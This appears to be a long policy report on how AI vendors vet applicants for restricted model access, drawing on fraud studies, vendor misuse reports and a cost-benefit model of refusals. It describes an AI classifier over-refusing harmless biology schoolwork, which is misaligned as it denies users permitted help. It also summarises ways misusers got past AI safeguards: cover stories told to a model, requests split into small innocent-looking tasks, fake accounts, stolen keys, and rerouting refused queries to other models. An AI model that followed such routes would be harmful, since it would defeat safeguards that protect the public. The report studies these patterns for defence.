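GAO's more recent work suggests that asking for evidence achieves little if nothing happens when the applicant fails to supply it. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, reports preliminary results from a test in which the federal marketplace approved subsidised health insurance for all four invented people who applied in October 2024. The marketplace asked some of them for documents to support their income, citizenship or Social Security numbers, received none, and covered them anyway. GAO then sought coverage for 20 invented people for 2025, and 18 still had it that September. Bagdoyan warns that the results cannot be generalised to everyone who enrols. The marketplace also has a duty to insure people who qualify, so it has more reason to be lenient than a vendor deciding who may write exploits.

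### Whether riskier applicants get more scrutiny

GAO's tests involved a few applicants each. A team of political scientists ran a much larger experiment on firms that set up companies for other people. Like banks, these firms are supposed to follow FATF principles on identifying real owners and scrutinising riskier customers.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which identity documents he would need. The researchers randomly varied the emails. Low-risk customers came from rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Corruption-risk customers came from countries such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. Terrorism-risk customers came from countries such as Yemen and worked for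 Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia.

Across all versions, 48% of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification. The next table covers the international part of the experiment, which included only a few US firms. The last two columns show percentages of the firms that replied, calculated from the published counts.

| Customer | No reply | Asked for certified photo ID | Asked for no ID |
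|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 37% | 13% |

Riskier customers got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply were about as likely to demand certified identification from a suspected terrorist financier as from a Norwegian consultant. Different firms may have replied to each customer, so comparisons in the last two columns are less reliable than those in the first. Findley and colleagues include the firms that didn't reply in the total, and by that measure demands for certified ID were less common for both riskier customers.

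Most of the firms that did not reply had reasons unrelated to risk. When the researchers sent them a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business, over 90% ignored that too.

The team later tested banks in a similar way, registering 12 real companies in places with different reputations and approaching 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more silence, but banks tended to accept or reject risky customers outright instead of investigating them. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the real owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude in *Banking bad?* (2024), their summary of the work, that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk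 and low-risk companies. They suggest that banks may simply follow habits and standard procedures. An AI vendor whose reviewers work through the same checklist for every applicant should also expect little distinction between high-risk and low-risk applicants.

The people doing the checking also respond to incentives. In the first experiment, when customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms that demanded certified ID fell from 19% to 14%. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority cut the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID from 11% to 8%. Elsewhere, mentioning FATF penalties made no clear difference. A vendor should therefore not let a salesperson who earns commission on an account decide whether to believe the customer's declaration.

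Countries' written rules were a poor guide to what firms did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared official ratings of countries' rules with the behaviour of 1,639 firms. The rating for rules on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour, and two other ratings explained almost none.

These experiments measured whether firms asked for identification, but nobody tested the firms with a forged passport. The results therefore give only an upper limit on how often firms would catch false identification, because a firm that never asks for identification can't catch a fake.

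### Borrowers who said they would move in

Covert tests show what happens when testers pose as applicants and lie, but not how many real applicants lie. The best evidence on that comes from mortgages, because US lenders ask borrowers how they will use the house. People who will live in it get better terms than investors who will rent it out or resell it. The usual contract requires the borrower to move in within 60 days and stay for at least a year, according to American Banker's *Trump foes' cases spotlight occupancy fraud risk*.

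Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023), in *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, studied 584,499 loans made between 2005 and 2017. They matched each loan to the borrower's credit records and classed a borrower as a fraudulent investor if three things were true:

- The borrower had declared that they would live in the property.
- Their address a year after the loan was the same as it had been just before it.
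- They then had more than one main mortgage.

Investors had a reason to lie about the use, and by this measure about a third of them did. These fraudulent investors peaked at 6.8% of borrowers in early 2006 and stayed at 2–3% after the housing bubble.

Investors who were honest about how they would use the property paid interest rates about 0.26 percentage points higher than similar investors who lied. On a $300,000 loan, the lie would save about $780 in the first year. It also let investors borrow more against the property than lenders would normally allow them to.

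This gain is small compared with the possible punishment, since a false statement on an American mortgage application can in principle lead to 30 years in prison. If a borrower gains $5,000 in total and regards the likely punishment as equivalent to losing $100,000, a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter him. A great many people lied, so they probably thought the risk was lower than that or the punishment much milder.

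Elul and colleagues write that when investors falsely tell a mortgage lender they will live in the home, the fraud is hard to detect until long after the loan is made. Banks that kept the loans, and so bore the losses, seemed no better at identifying these investors than lenders that sold their loans. The fraudulent investors also defaulted at a rate 75% higher than similar investors who told the truth.

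The researchers had to infer fraud from records, so some of the borrowers may have been unlucky instead of dishonest. A family might buy a house intending to move in, then fail to sell the old one and stay where it was. The Philadelphia Fed's *From Deceit to Default* tested this possibility using several measures of weak housing markets, which explained little of the apparent fraud. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to account for most of the cases, but it could still account for any individual one.

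The estimate could also be too low. The researchers left out borrowers who had only one mortgage and had not moved in as they had declared they would. This group made up about 12% of the self-declared owner-occupiers and probably included both honest and dishonest borrowers. The data also cover only approved loans, so they don't show how many liars the lenders turned away.

The mortgage case shows that ordinary people who have given their real names will misdescribe their use if the benefit is clear and nobody checks afterwards. But the rate of a third can't be used to predict how many applicants for AI access would do the same, because mortgage borrowers mostly wanted to save money and many may have seen the lie as a formality.

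### Signing an honesty statement

Many forms ask the applicant to sign a statement that the answers are true. Signing is easy, so by itself it should not deter anyone who has already decided to lie. It might still deter people who are undecided by reminding them of their own standards.

For several years, there seemed to be good evidence for an easy way to strengthen this effect. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top of a form, before answering, than at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment with 101 people, 37% of those who signed first overstated their score on a puzzle, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last. Higher mileage can mean a higher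 premium, so the researchers took this as a sign of honesty.

Later experiments did not reproduce the effect. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran five variations on the idea with 4,559 people, then repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. The team included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper.

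In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog that examines suspicious research data, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance figures. The miles customers had supposedly driven were spread almost evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none higher, whereas real mileages cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the paper the following month, so a vendor has no good reason to expect more honest answers from moving the signature to the top of the form.

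The failed replications tested where people sign, so they don't show that honesty statements are useless. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in an online tax game. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

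The participants were playing for small sums and had no prior plan to deceive anyone. An oath might persuade a busy product manager to mention that his chatbot will also talk to children, but it is much less likely to stop a ransomware group from lying. The warranty on OpenAI's form matters more for its legal effect, which increases F for applicants OpenAI can find.

### Testing a vendor's own review

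A vendor that wants to know its detection rate can copy GAO and send false applications to its reviewers. Kutz describes GAO's procedure. Senior managers decided whether each test was within the agency's authority and whether it could hurt anyone. Investigators wrote a plan covering the objectives, the legal issues and each step, and used only publicly available information and equipment. They stopped if they found an immediate danger to the public, and afterwards they briefed the organisation they had deceived.

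A private company can't copy all of this. GAO made counterfeit driving licences and birth certificates, which could be a crime for anyone else. For the same reason, the academics who studied company formation never signed a legal document in a false name. An AI vendor should run its tests using real people with their own passports and properly registered companies, so that only the declared use and the evidence for it are false. This is also a better experiment, because the vendor learns whether its reviewers can spot a false declared use when the identity is genuine.

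The test could run as follows:

1. An executive outside the review team authorises it, and lawyers approve the plan. Any outside firm that checks identities for the vendor agrees to take part.
2. The vendor tells its reviewers that tests will happen during the year, but not when.
3. Testers prepare 60 applications with a false use. Most contain something that a careful reviewer could discover, such as a client who has never heard of the applicant or a website that advertises a different service. A few contain no such clue.
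4. The vendor recruits 60 genuine small firms to submit truthful applications with similar-looking gaps, such as a new website.
5. The vendor mixes all 120 with its normal applications and assigns them to reviewers at random.
6. If a reviewer approves a false application, the person running the test blocks the account before anyone can use it.
7. The vendor records which question or check exposed each lie, briefs the reviewers and fixes the weaknesses.

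A reviewer who refused every applicant would have a perfect detection rate, so the truthful applications are needed to measure how many honest firms the vendor turns away to catch the liars.

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60 false applications, or 75%, with a margin of error from about 63% to 84%. By the formula above, a 75% rate would deter somebody with $50,000 to gain if getting caught cost him at least $17,000. At 63%, the penalty would have to be about $29,000. If the vendor can't impose a penalty that large, it needs better checks or has to offer less.

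The test would probably overstate how often the review catches skilled criminals, who can use stolen identities, bribe a real client or spend a year building a reputation. It could also understate the review's effect in some ways. A real smuggler might have furnished the rented offices that GAO left empty, but he might also have withdrawn when the examiner announced a visit. An employee of the vendor risks nothing by lying, so the test can't measure how many people the review deters from applying.

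The test also misses customers whose use drifts from what they declared, and criminals who buy access from a customer the vendor has already approved. The vendor could extend it by keeping some test accounts open and having the testers send harmless requests that don't fit the declared use, to see whether anyone notices.

Planted applications also cannot show how many real applicants lie, because the vendor decides how many false ones to send. To estimate that, the vendor would need to check genuine customers afterwards, as the mortgage researchers did. It could pick 200 approved accounts at random, wait six months, and compare each customer's declared use with what that customer had asked the model to do.

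## What reports of AI misuse show about declared use

Testers who plant false applications mean no harm, so their tests show little about how real criminals present themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on misuse they have stopped are better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers spies, scammers, propagandists, surveillance firms and weapons engineers whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

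Four questions help to work out what a case reveals about use declarations:

- What did the customer tell the vendor at sign-up?
- What did the user tell the model in conversation?
- Whose account was it?
- What exposed the misuse?

| Case | Told the vendor at sign-up | Told the model | Account | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Not reported | That they worked for legitimate security firms | Several accounts, owners not reported | Sustained activity |
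| Social media "probe" | Not reported | That a government client wanted it | Apparently the user's own | Not reported |
| Iranian propaganda offices | Foreign phone numbers; declared use not reported | Their employers, locations and roles | Their own | Internal investigation |
| Chinese anti-torpedo proposal | Not reported | Posed as a US defence manufacturer, here or at sign-up | Apparently the user's own | Internal investigation |
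| Malaysian election platform | Not reported | Not reported, though the platform posed as a tool against disinformation | Apparently the operator's own | Internal detection systems |
| Dating apps with fake people | Not reported | Instructions that read like an ordinary companion app's | Throwaway accounts and employees' own | Not reported |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Not reported | What the platform should do | One consultant's own | Not reported |
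| Attacks on European political parties | Nothing, since others had signed up | Not reported | Legitimate customers', through stolen keys | Not reported |

The vendors in these cases have not published what use the customer declared, if any, and most ordinary customers never have to declare one. The cases therefore show a good deal about how people disguise a use from a model, but much less about how they would lie to a reviewer.

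### A cover story for the model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly chose the targets and approved the major steps.

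The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

An applicant for Anthropic's Red Team Access makes much the same claim to a reviewer who can check it. The espionage group had to persuade only the model, and no one checked any evidence from it, so its success is not an example of failed vetting.

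The case also does not show that vetting would have stopped the group, since a government could afford to set up a convincing security firm. But if the group had declared that it was doing authorised testing, all 30 of those organisations would have had to be its clients, and Anthropic could have found that the claim was false by calling almost any of them.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. By then the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the full extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

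### Users who told the model the truth

Other users made little effort to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The user said the tool was for a government client and would scan sites such as Facebook and Reddit for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content.

Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give warning when certain people travelled. OpenAI banned both users. Neither had asked ChatGPT to carry out any surveillance, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used either system.

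Some later users were even more open about what they were doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian romance scam who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". It also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

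OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on China. They then uploaded work reports that explained their objectives and how they planned to avoid detection on social media. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients.

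Users have a reason to be open with a model, since it can write a better proposal if they say who the client is, but they have a reason to disclose less on a reviewer's form. The same person might therefore write "business documents" on the form and then describe a police surveillance system to the model.

The Iranian propaganda offices registered with foreign phone numbers and VPNs because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. But in conversation they repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles, and some of their documents carried official branding.

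The contradiction was even clearer in the case of a Russian procurement manager who was trying to buy German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a Chinese distributor. The manager claimed that the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude draft briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A vendor that keeps records can sometimes find both the cover story and the real purpose in the same account.

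### Plausible descriptions of prohibited work

Reviewers would have the most difficulty with cases where an innocent description of the use would have been at least partly true. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy in-app coins to keep messaging after reaching a quota. The studio also hired real people for video calls so that users would believe the other profiles were genuine.

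The studio deceived its users by advertising the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. If the studio had declared a "companion app", its requests would have matched that declaration. A reviewer could have found the deception by comparing the declaration with the studio's advertisements, much as the FDA compares a label with a sales brochure.

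The same check might have worked on the Malaysian election platform. Its operators presented it as a defence against disinformation, but their documentation called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. When Claude refused a request, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

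A reviewer could have identified some surveillance firms just by searching for their names. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described the company's surveillance product three years earlier, based on a leaked brochure. Anthropic does not report whether the customer gave the company's name at sign-up.

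S2T's work resembled the way the coffee-machine manufacturer tracked its critics. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for the authors' locations, demographic groups and political leanings. A declaration as vague as "social media analysis" would have covered this work.

In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the feature that wrote a dossier on any phone number. Declaring the use as "software development" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the surveillance. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform was already finished and runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

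An accurate account history can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building a swarm of armed drones. The group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, and had created its accounts months before it began the drone project. Anthropic does not report what use the freelancers declared, so readers cannot tell whether they lied at the start or changed their use later.

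The user who drafted the anti-torpedo proposal posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, though Anthropic assessed that the proposal was for the Chinese navy. Anthropic prohibits anyone from using Claude to design weapons, so a real American manufacturer would not have been allowed to do this either. At best, the false identity could have helped the user get round the ban on customers in China.

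### Scientists with genuine research

Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. They all accessed Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve, some through resellers.

In one case, a researcher was using Claude to develop painkillers and antidepressants from animal venoms. But the work also covered molecules that cause paralysis, and it belonged to a state-supported programme in a country whose research on such toxins had raised concern in international compliance assessments. Anthropic's safety classifier mostly let the work through, as designed, because it mainly guards against help with known biological weapons.

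In another case, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists. It hid their location and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers later changed it so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

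Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in this kind of work, and that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The first conclusion follows from the cases, but the second is less certain because a reviewer would also have trouble identifying intent. The venom researcher, for example, could truthfully have written "developing new painkillers" on a form.

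A programme would have helped here mainly by checking the institution and its location. It would also have required Anthropic to keep records, which would have made the chikungunya platform harder to hide. The written declaration would probably have helped least, since, as Anthropic points out, scientists may not know the aim of their own research. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

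### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A company can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. This is a standard method when the other model's owner agrees. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it covertly with Claude.

The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and switched to another pool when Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000. Most requests were for things honest customers also want, such as software engineering. The use was prohibited because of what Alibaba did with the answers afterwards, which a vendor can infer only from patterns across many accounts.

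Moonshot, another of the seven, went further and passed Claude requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers had real purposes and had never dealt with Anthropic, so even an honest description of their use would not have revealed why the accounts existed.

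A use declaration is a weak defence against fake accounts created in bulk, because someone who has invented 5,000 identities can write a harmless-sounding declaration for each. A check that cost the applicant even $100 per account would be more of an obstacle, since 5,000 accounts would then cost $500,000.

### Stolen credentials

Some attackers never have to declare anything because they use someone else's account. A customer's software usually identifies itself to the vendor with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Customers sometimes leave these keys in published code or apps, where criminals find them. Criminals also steal keys from companies they have broken into.

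In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of them. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

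Someone who steals a key can sell it or use the model for free, and the vendor's records will attribute the activity to the key's legitimate owner. The owner may have truthfully declared how it planned to use the model and passed every check, but this offers no protection against a thief who never made such a declaration.

The declaration can still help expose the theft. If a publisher declared that it summarises manuscripts, and someone starts using its key to probe political parties' websites, either the publisher lied or somebody else has the key. The vendor should suspend the key and phone the publisher before accusing it of anything.

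Comparing an account's activity with its declared use works badly when the account is stolen from a customer approved for penetration testing. The thief's attacks then look like the approved use, and the thief may also get past blocks that would stop an ordinary customer. This makes approved customers especially valuable targets. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

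Criminals can also hijack identity checks. One Russian-speaking group sent victims to fake verification pages that passed the victims' details to a real service. Each victim completed a genuine check and the group then took over the verified session, so the service had correctly verified a real person who was not the one using the account.

### How misuse came to light

The largest published set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The study does not give the number of accounts found by each method, and it does not mention any account that Anthropic caught by comparing requests with a declared use.

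Of the 832 users, 560 had sought help with writing malware, while only 54 had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had much higher risk scores on average. The number of techniques someone used was a poor guide to risk. The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk users had used more techniques. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out long sequences of steps by itself.

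Skill was a poor guide too. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that an inexperienced applicant could do little harm.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), much of the activity the company found fell into a "gray zone" of tasks that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating text, modifying code or building a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests.

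AI vendors found some of the misuse through tips from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who investigate the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI traced another Russian operation from a lead from Meta. These tips matter because a vendor usually can't see what happens to a text after the user copies it.

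### Cases that nobody sees

A case becomes public only if the vendor detects it, understands it well enough to describe it, and thinks it worth publishing. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. OpenAI calls its surveillance cases a limited snapshot. Guru and colleagues included only the accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify.

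Published cases can't show how often customers lie about their use, because they leave out the liars who weren't caught. A vendor that publishes ten cases of false declarations might have caught half of 20 liars, or one in a thousand of 10,000.

Misuse reports also cannot show how many people the form deterred, because they do not include anyone who read the questions, decided the risk was too great and closed the page.

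Selection affects which kinds of cases are reported, as well as how many. A user who names an employer is much easier to identify than one who keeps to a consistent cover story, so frank users are probably overrepresented. People who hide their location are probably overrepresented too, because Anthropic and OpenAI both bar customers in China and have reason to look for them. An American impostor with a real company and an unremarkable declared use might never attract attention.

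Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In the 832-account study, the share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The cases are still good evidence of what is possible. A single month-long campaign on stolen keys shows that an honest declaration can't protect an account. Vendors could easily make their reports more useful by stating, for each case, whether the customer had declared a use and what the declaration said.

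### The most restricted models

Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, with certain subjects blocked, but the general public cannot use Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. The low number of cases is not enough to show that vetting works.

Two groups tried to gain access to protected capabilities and failed. A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole keys from one AI company and then attacked about 30 others in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and none worked. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that it considered less protected.

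Neither attempt tested a use declaration. The criminals tried to break in instead of applying, and Zhipu ran into technical safeguards on a model that anyone could use. Zhipu's switch also shows that a safeguard can move misuse to another model without preventing it.

In April 2026 another group, a small one from a private online forum, did gain access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

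By Anthropic's description, its September misuse cases do not include this incident, so a report of no misuse on Mythos does not rule out unauthorised access. The group did not need to lie about its intended use because it bypassed the application altogether.

The small number of users is another reason to expect few cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 5,000 leads to a published case and that a restricted programme has 2,000 accounts. Even if its members were no more honest than other users, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no cases. Mythos Preview was also available for only about five of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers.

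These models had several safeguards at once, including limited access, classifiers and monitoring. If the safeguards reduced misuse, the published cases can't show how much of the reduction came from asking people how they would use the model. It would be more direct evidence if a reviewer caught an applicant making a false declaration and that person then used another model to attack someone, but none of these reports describes such a case.

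## Setting the standard for approval

Even after its checks, a vendor will be unsure about many applicants and must decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. With a stricter standard, it will miss less misuse but refuse more honest applicants. The right balance depends on how rare dishonest applicants are and how much harm one could do.

### Why most refusals fall on honest applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted-access programme and 100 of them intend a prohibited use. Reviewers catch 70% of those 100 and wrongly refuse 5% of the other 9,900. Later, dishonest applicants learn what to say and the catch rate falls to 20%. The figures are invented for illustration.

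| | Catch rate of 70% | Catch rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 70 | 20 |
| False refusals | 495 | 495 |
| Total refusals | 565 | 515 |
| Missed misuse | 30 | 80 |
| Total approvals | 9,435 | 9,485 |
| Share of refused applicants who intended misuse | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of approved applicants who intend misuse | 0.32% | 0.84% |

When the base rate, the share of applicants who intend misuse, is 1%, reviewers who correctly judge 95% of honest applicants and 70% of dishonest ones will mostly turn away honest people. About seven in eight of those they refuse will be honest, because there are 99 honest applicants for every dishonest one and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of them. If only 10 in every 10,000 applicants intended misuse, reviewers would correctly refuse 7 people and wrongly refuse about 500.

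A vendor should therefore not pass the names of refused applicants to other vendors as if it had caught them lying.

The vendor could easily overlook the fall in the catch rate. Missed misuse rises from 30 to 80, but refusals drop by only 9%, and the vendor does not know which refusals were correct. It would need planted applications or later checks on approved customers to detect the fall.

### Weighing harm against false refusals

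Let p be the chance that an applicant intends misuse, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if so, and C the cost of refusing an honest applicant. Refusing is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (H + C)

Suppose a false refusal costs an honest customer $2,000 in lost work. If a spammer would do $500 of harm, the vendor should refuse only applicants who are more than 80% likely to be spammers. For a criminal who would do $50,000 of damage with ransomware, the threshold falls to 3.8%. For biological weapons, suppose each malicious applicant the vendor approves has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $1 million, and the threshold is 0.2%.

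The next table applies these costs to 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 intend misuse. Lenient reviewers catch 40% of the dishonest applicants and refuse 1% of the honest ones. Moderate reviewers are those in the example above, who catch 70%. Strict reviewers catch 95% but refuse 40% of honest applicants. Each review takes half an hour and costs $30. The figures are total expected costs in millions of dollars, including harm, false refusals and reviewers' time.

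| Policy | Spam | Ransomware | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.05 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Lenient review | 0.5 | 3.5 | 60.5 |
| Moderate review | 1.3 | 2.8 | 31.3 |
| Strict review | 8.2 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Refuse everyone | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Approving everyone costs the least when the risk is spam, moderate review when it is ransomware, and strict review when it is biological weapons. For biological weapons, refusing everyone is also better than moderate review, because 0.32% of applicants approved under moderate review still intend misuse, which is above the 0.2% threshold. A vendor that can't yet review biologists strictly may therefore do best to refuse them all for now.

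If dishonest applicants learn what to say and the catch rate falls to 20%, reviewing applicants for ransomware costs $5.3 million in total. That is slightly more than approving everyone would cost, so the vendor should fix the review or drop it.

The biological weapons column is the least reliable, because nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a factor of ten, and the cost of a false refusal is also uncertain. If losing access cost each honest biologist $20,000, perhaps by delaying a new drug, moderate review would be cheapest, at about $40 million. A vendor that worries about attacks but ignores lost research will set its standard too high.

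### The biology block on Fable 5

Anthropic chose a very strict standard for biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its biology safeguards judge requests instead of applicants, but they involve the same trade-off.

Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its newest models could do more real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

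Diversions, which Anthropic calls fallbacks, occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting every topic. The average says little about biologists, since most people were using the model for something else. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 15 harmless exam questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
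|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. With so few questions, the difference between the virology and high-school biology results could be chance, but the classifier was plainly blocking schoolwork.

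Professional testers also encountered the block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Exam questions about concepts are probably much less likely to trigger a block than requests to find or exploit flaws, which may explain why the table shows zero for computer security despite Vals AI's result.

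Anthropic knew that the block would frustrate legitimate users, but explained in August that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It achieved the 85% cut in biology fallbacks by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it. Requests it still diverted now went to Opus 5.

| | June 2026 launch | After the August 2026 revision |
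|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | Mostly diverted | Mostly answered |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Diverted | Still diverted |
| Biology fallbacks, with the launch as 100 | 100 | About 15 |

A vendor can reduce false refusals by accepting more risk or by getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic presents the August revision mainly as an improvement in accuracy, and says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. It did not publish the share of these requests that the classifier misses, so outsiders can see the benefit to users but can't tell whether more misuse now gets through.

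Users kept complaining about the blocks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that harmless requests had stopped some people's sessions mid-task, and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Professional biologists still face the block on the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic says biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives, but an honest user whose request is wrongly blocked this way still pays for it.

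### Waiting times and complaints

Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program gives target times for decisions but no approval rate. The evidence on wrongly refused applicants therefore comes mostly from a few people who wrote about applying. People are more likely to write when they are delighted or angry, so these accounts can't show how often the program approves applicants.

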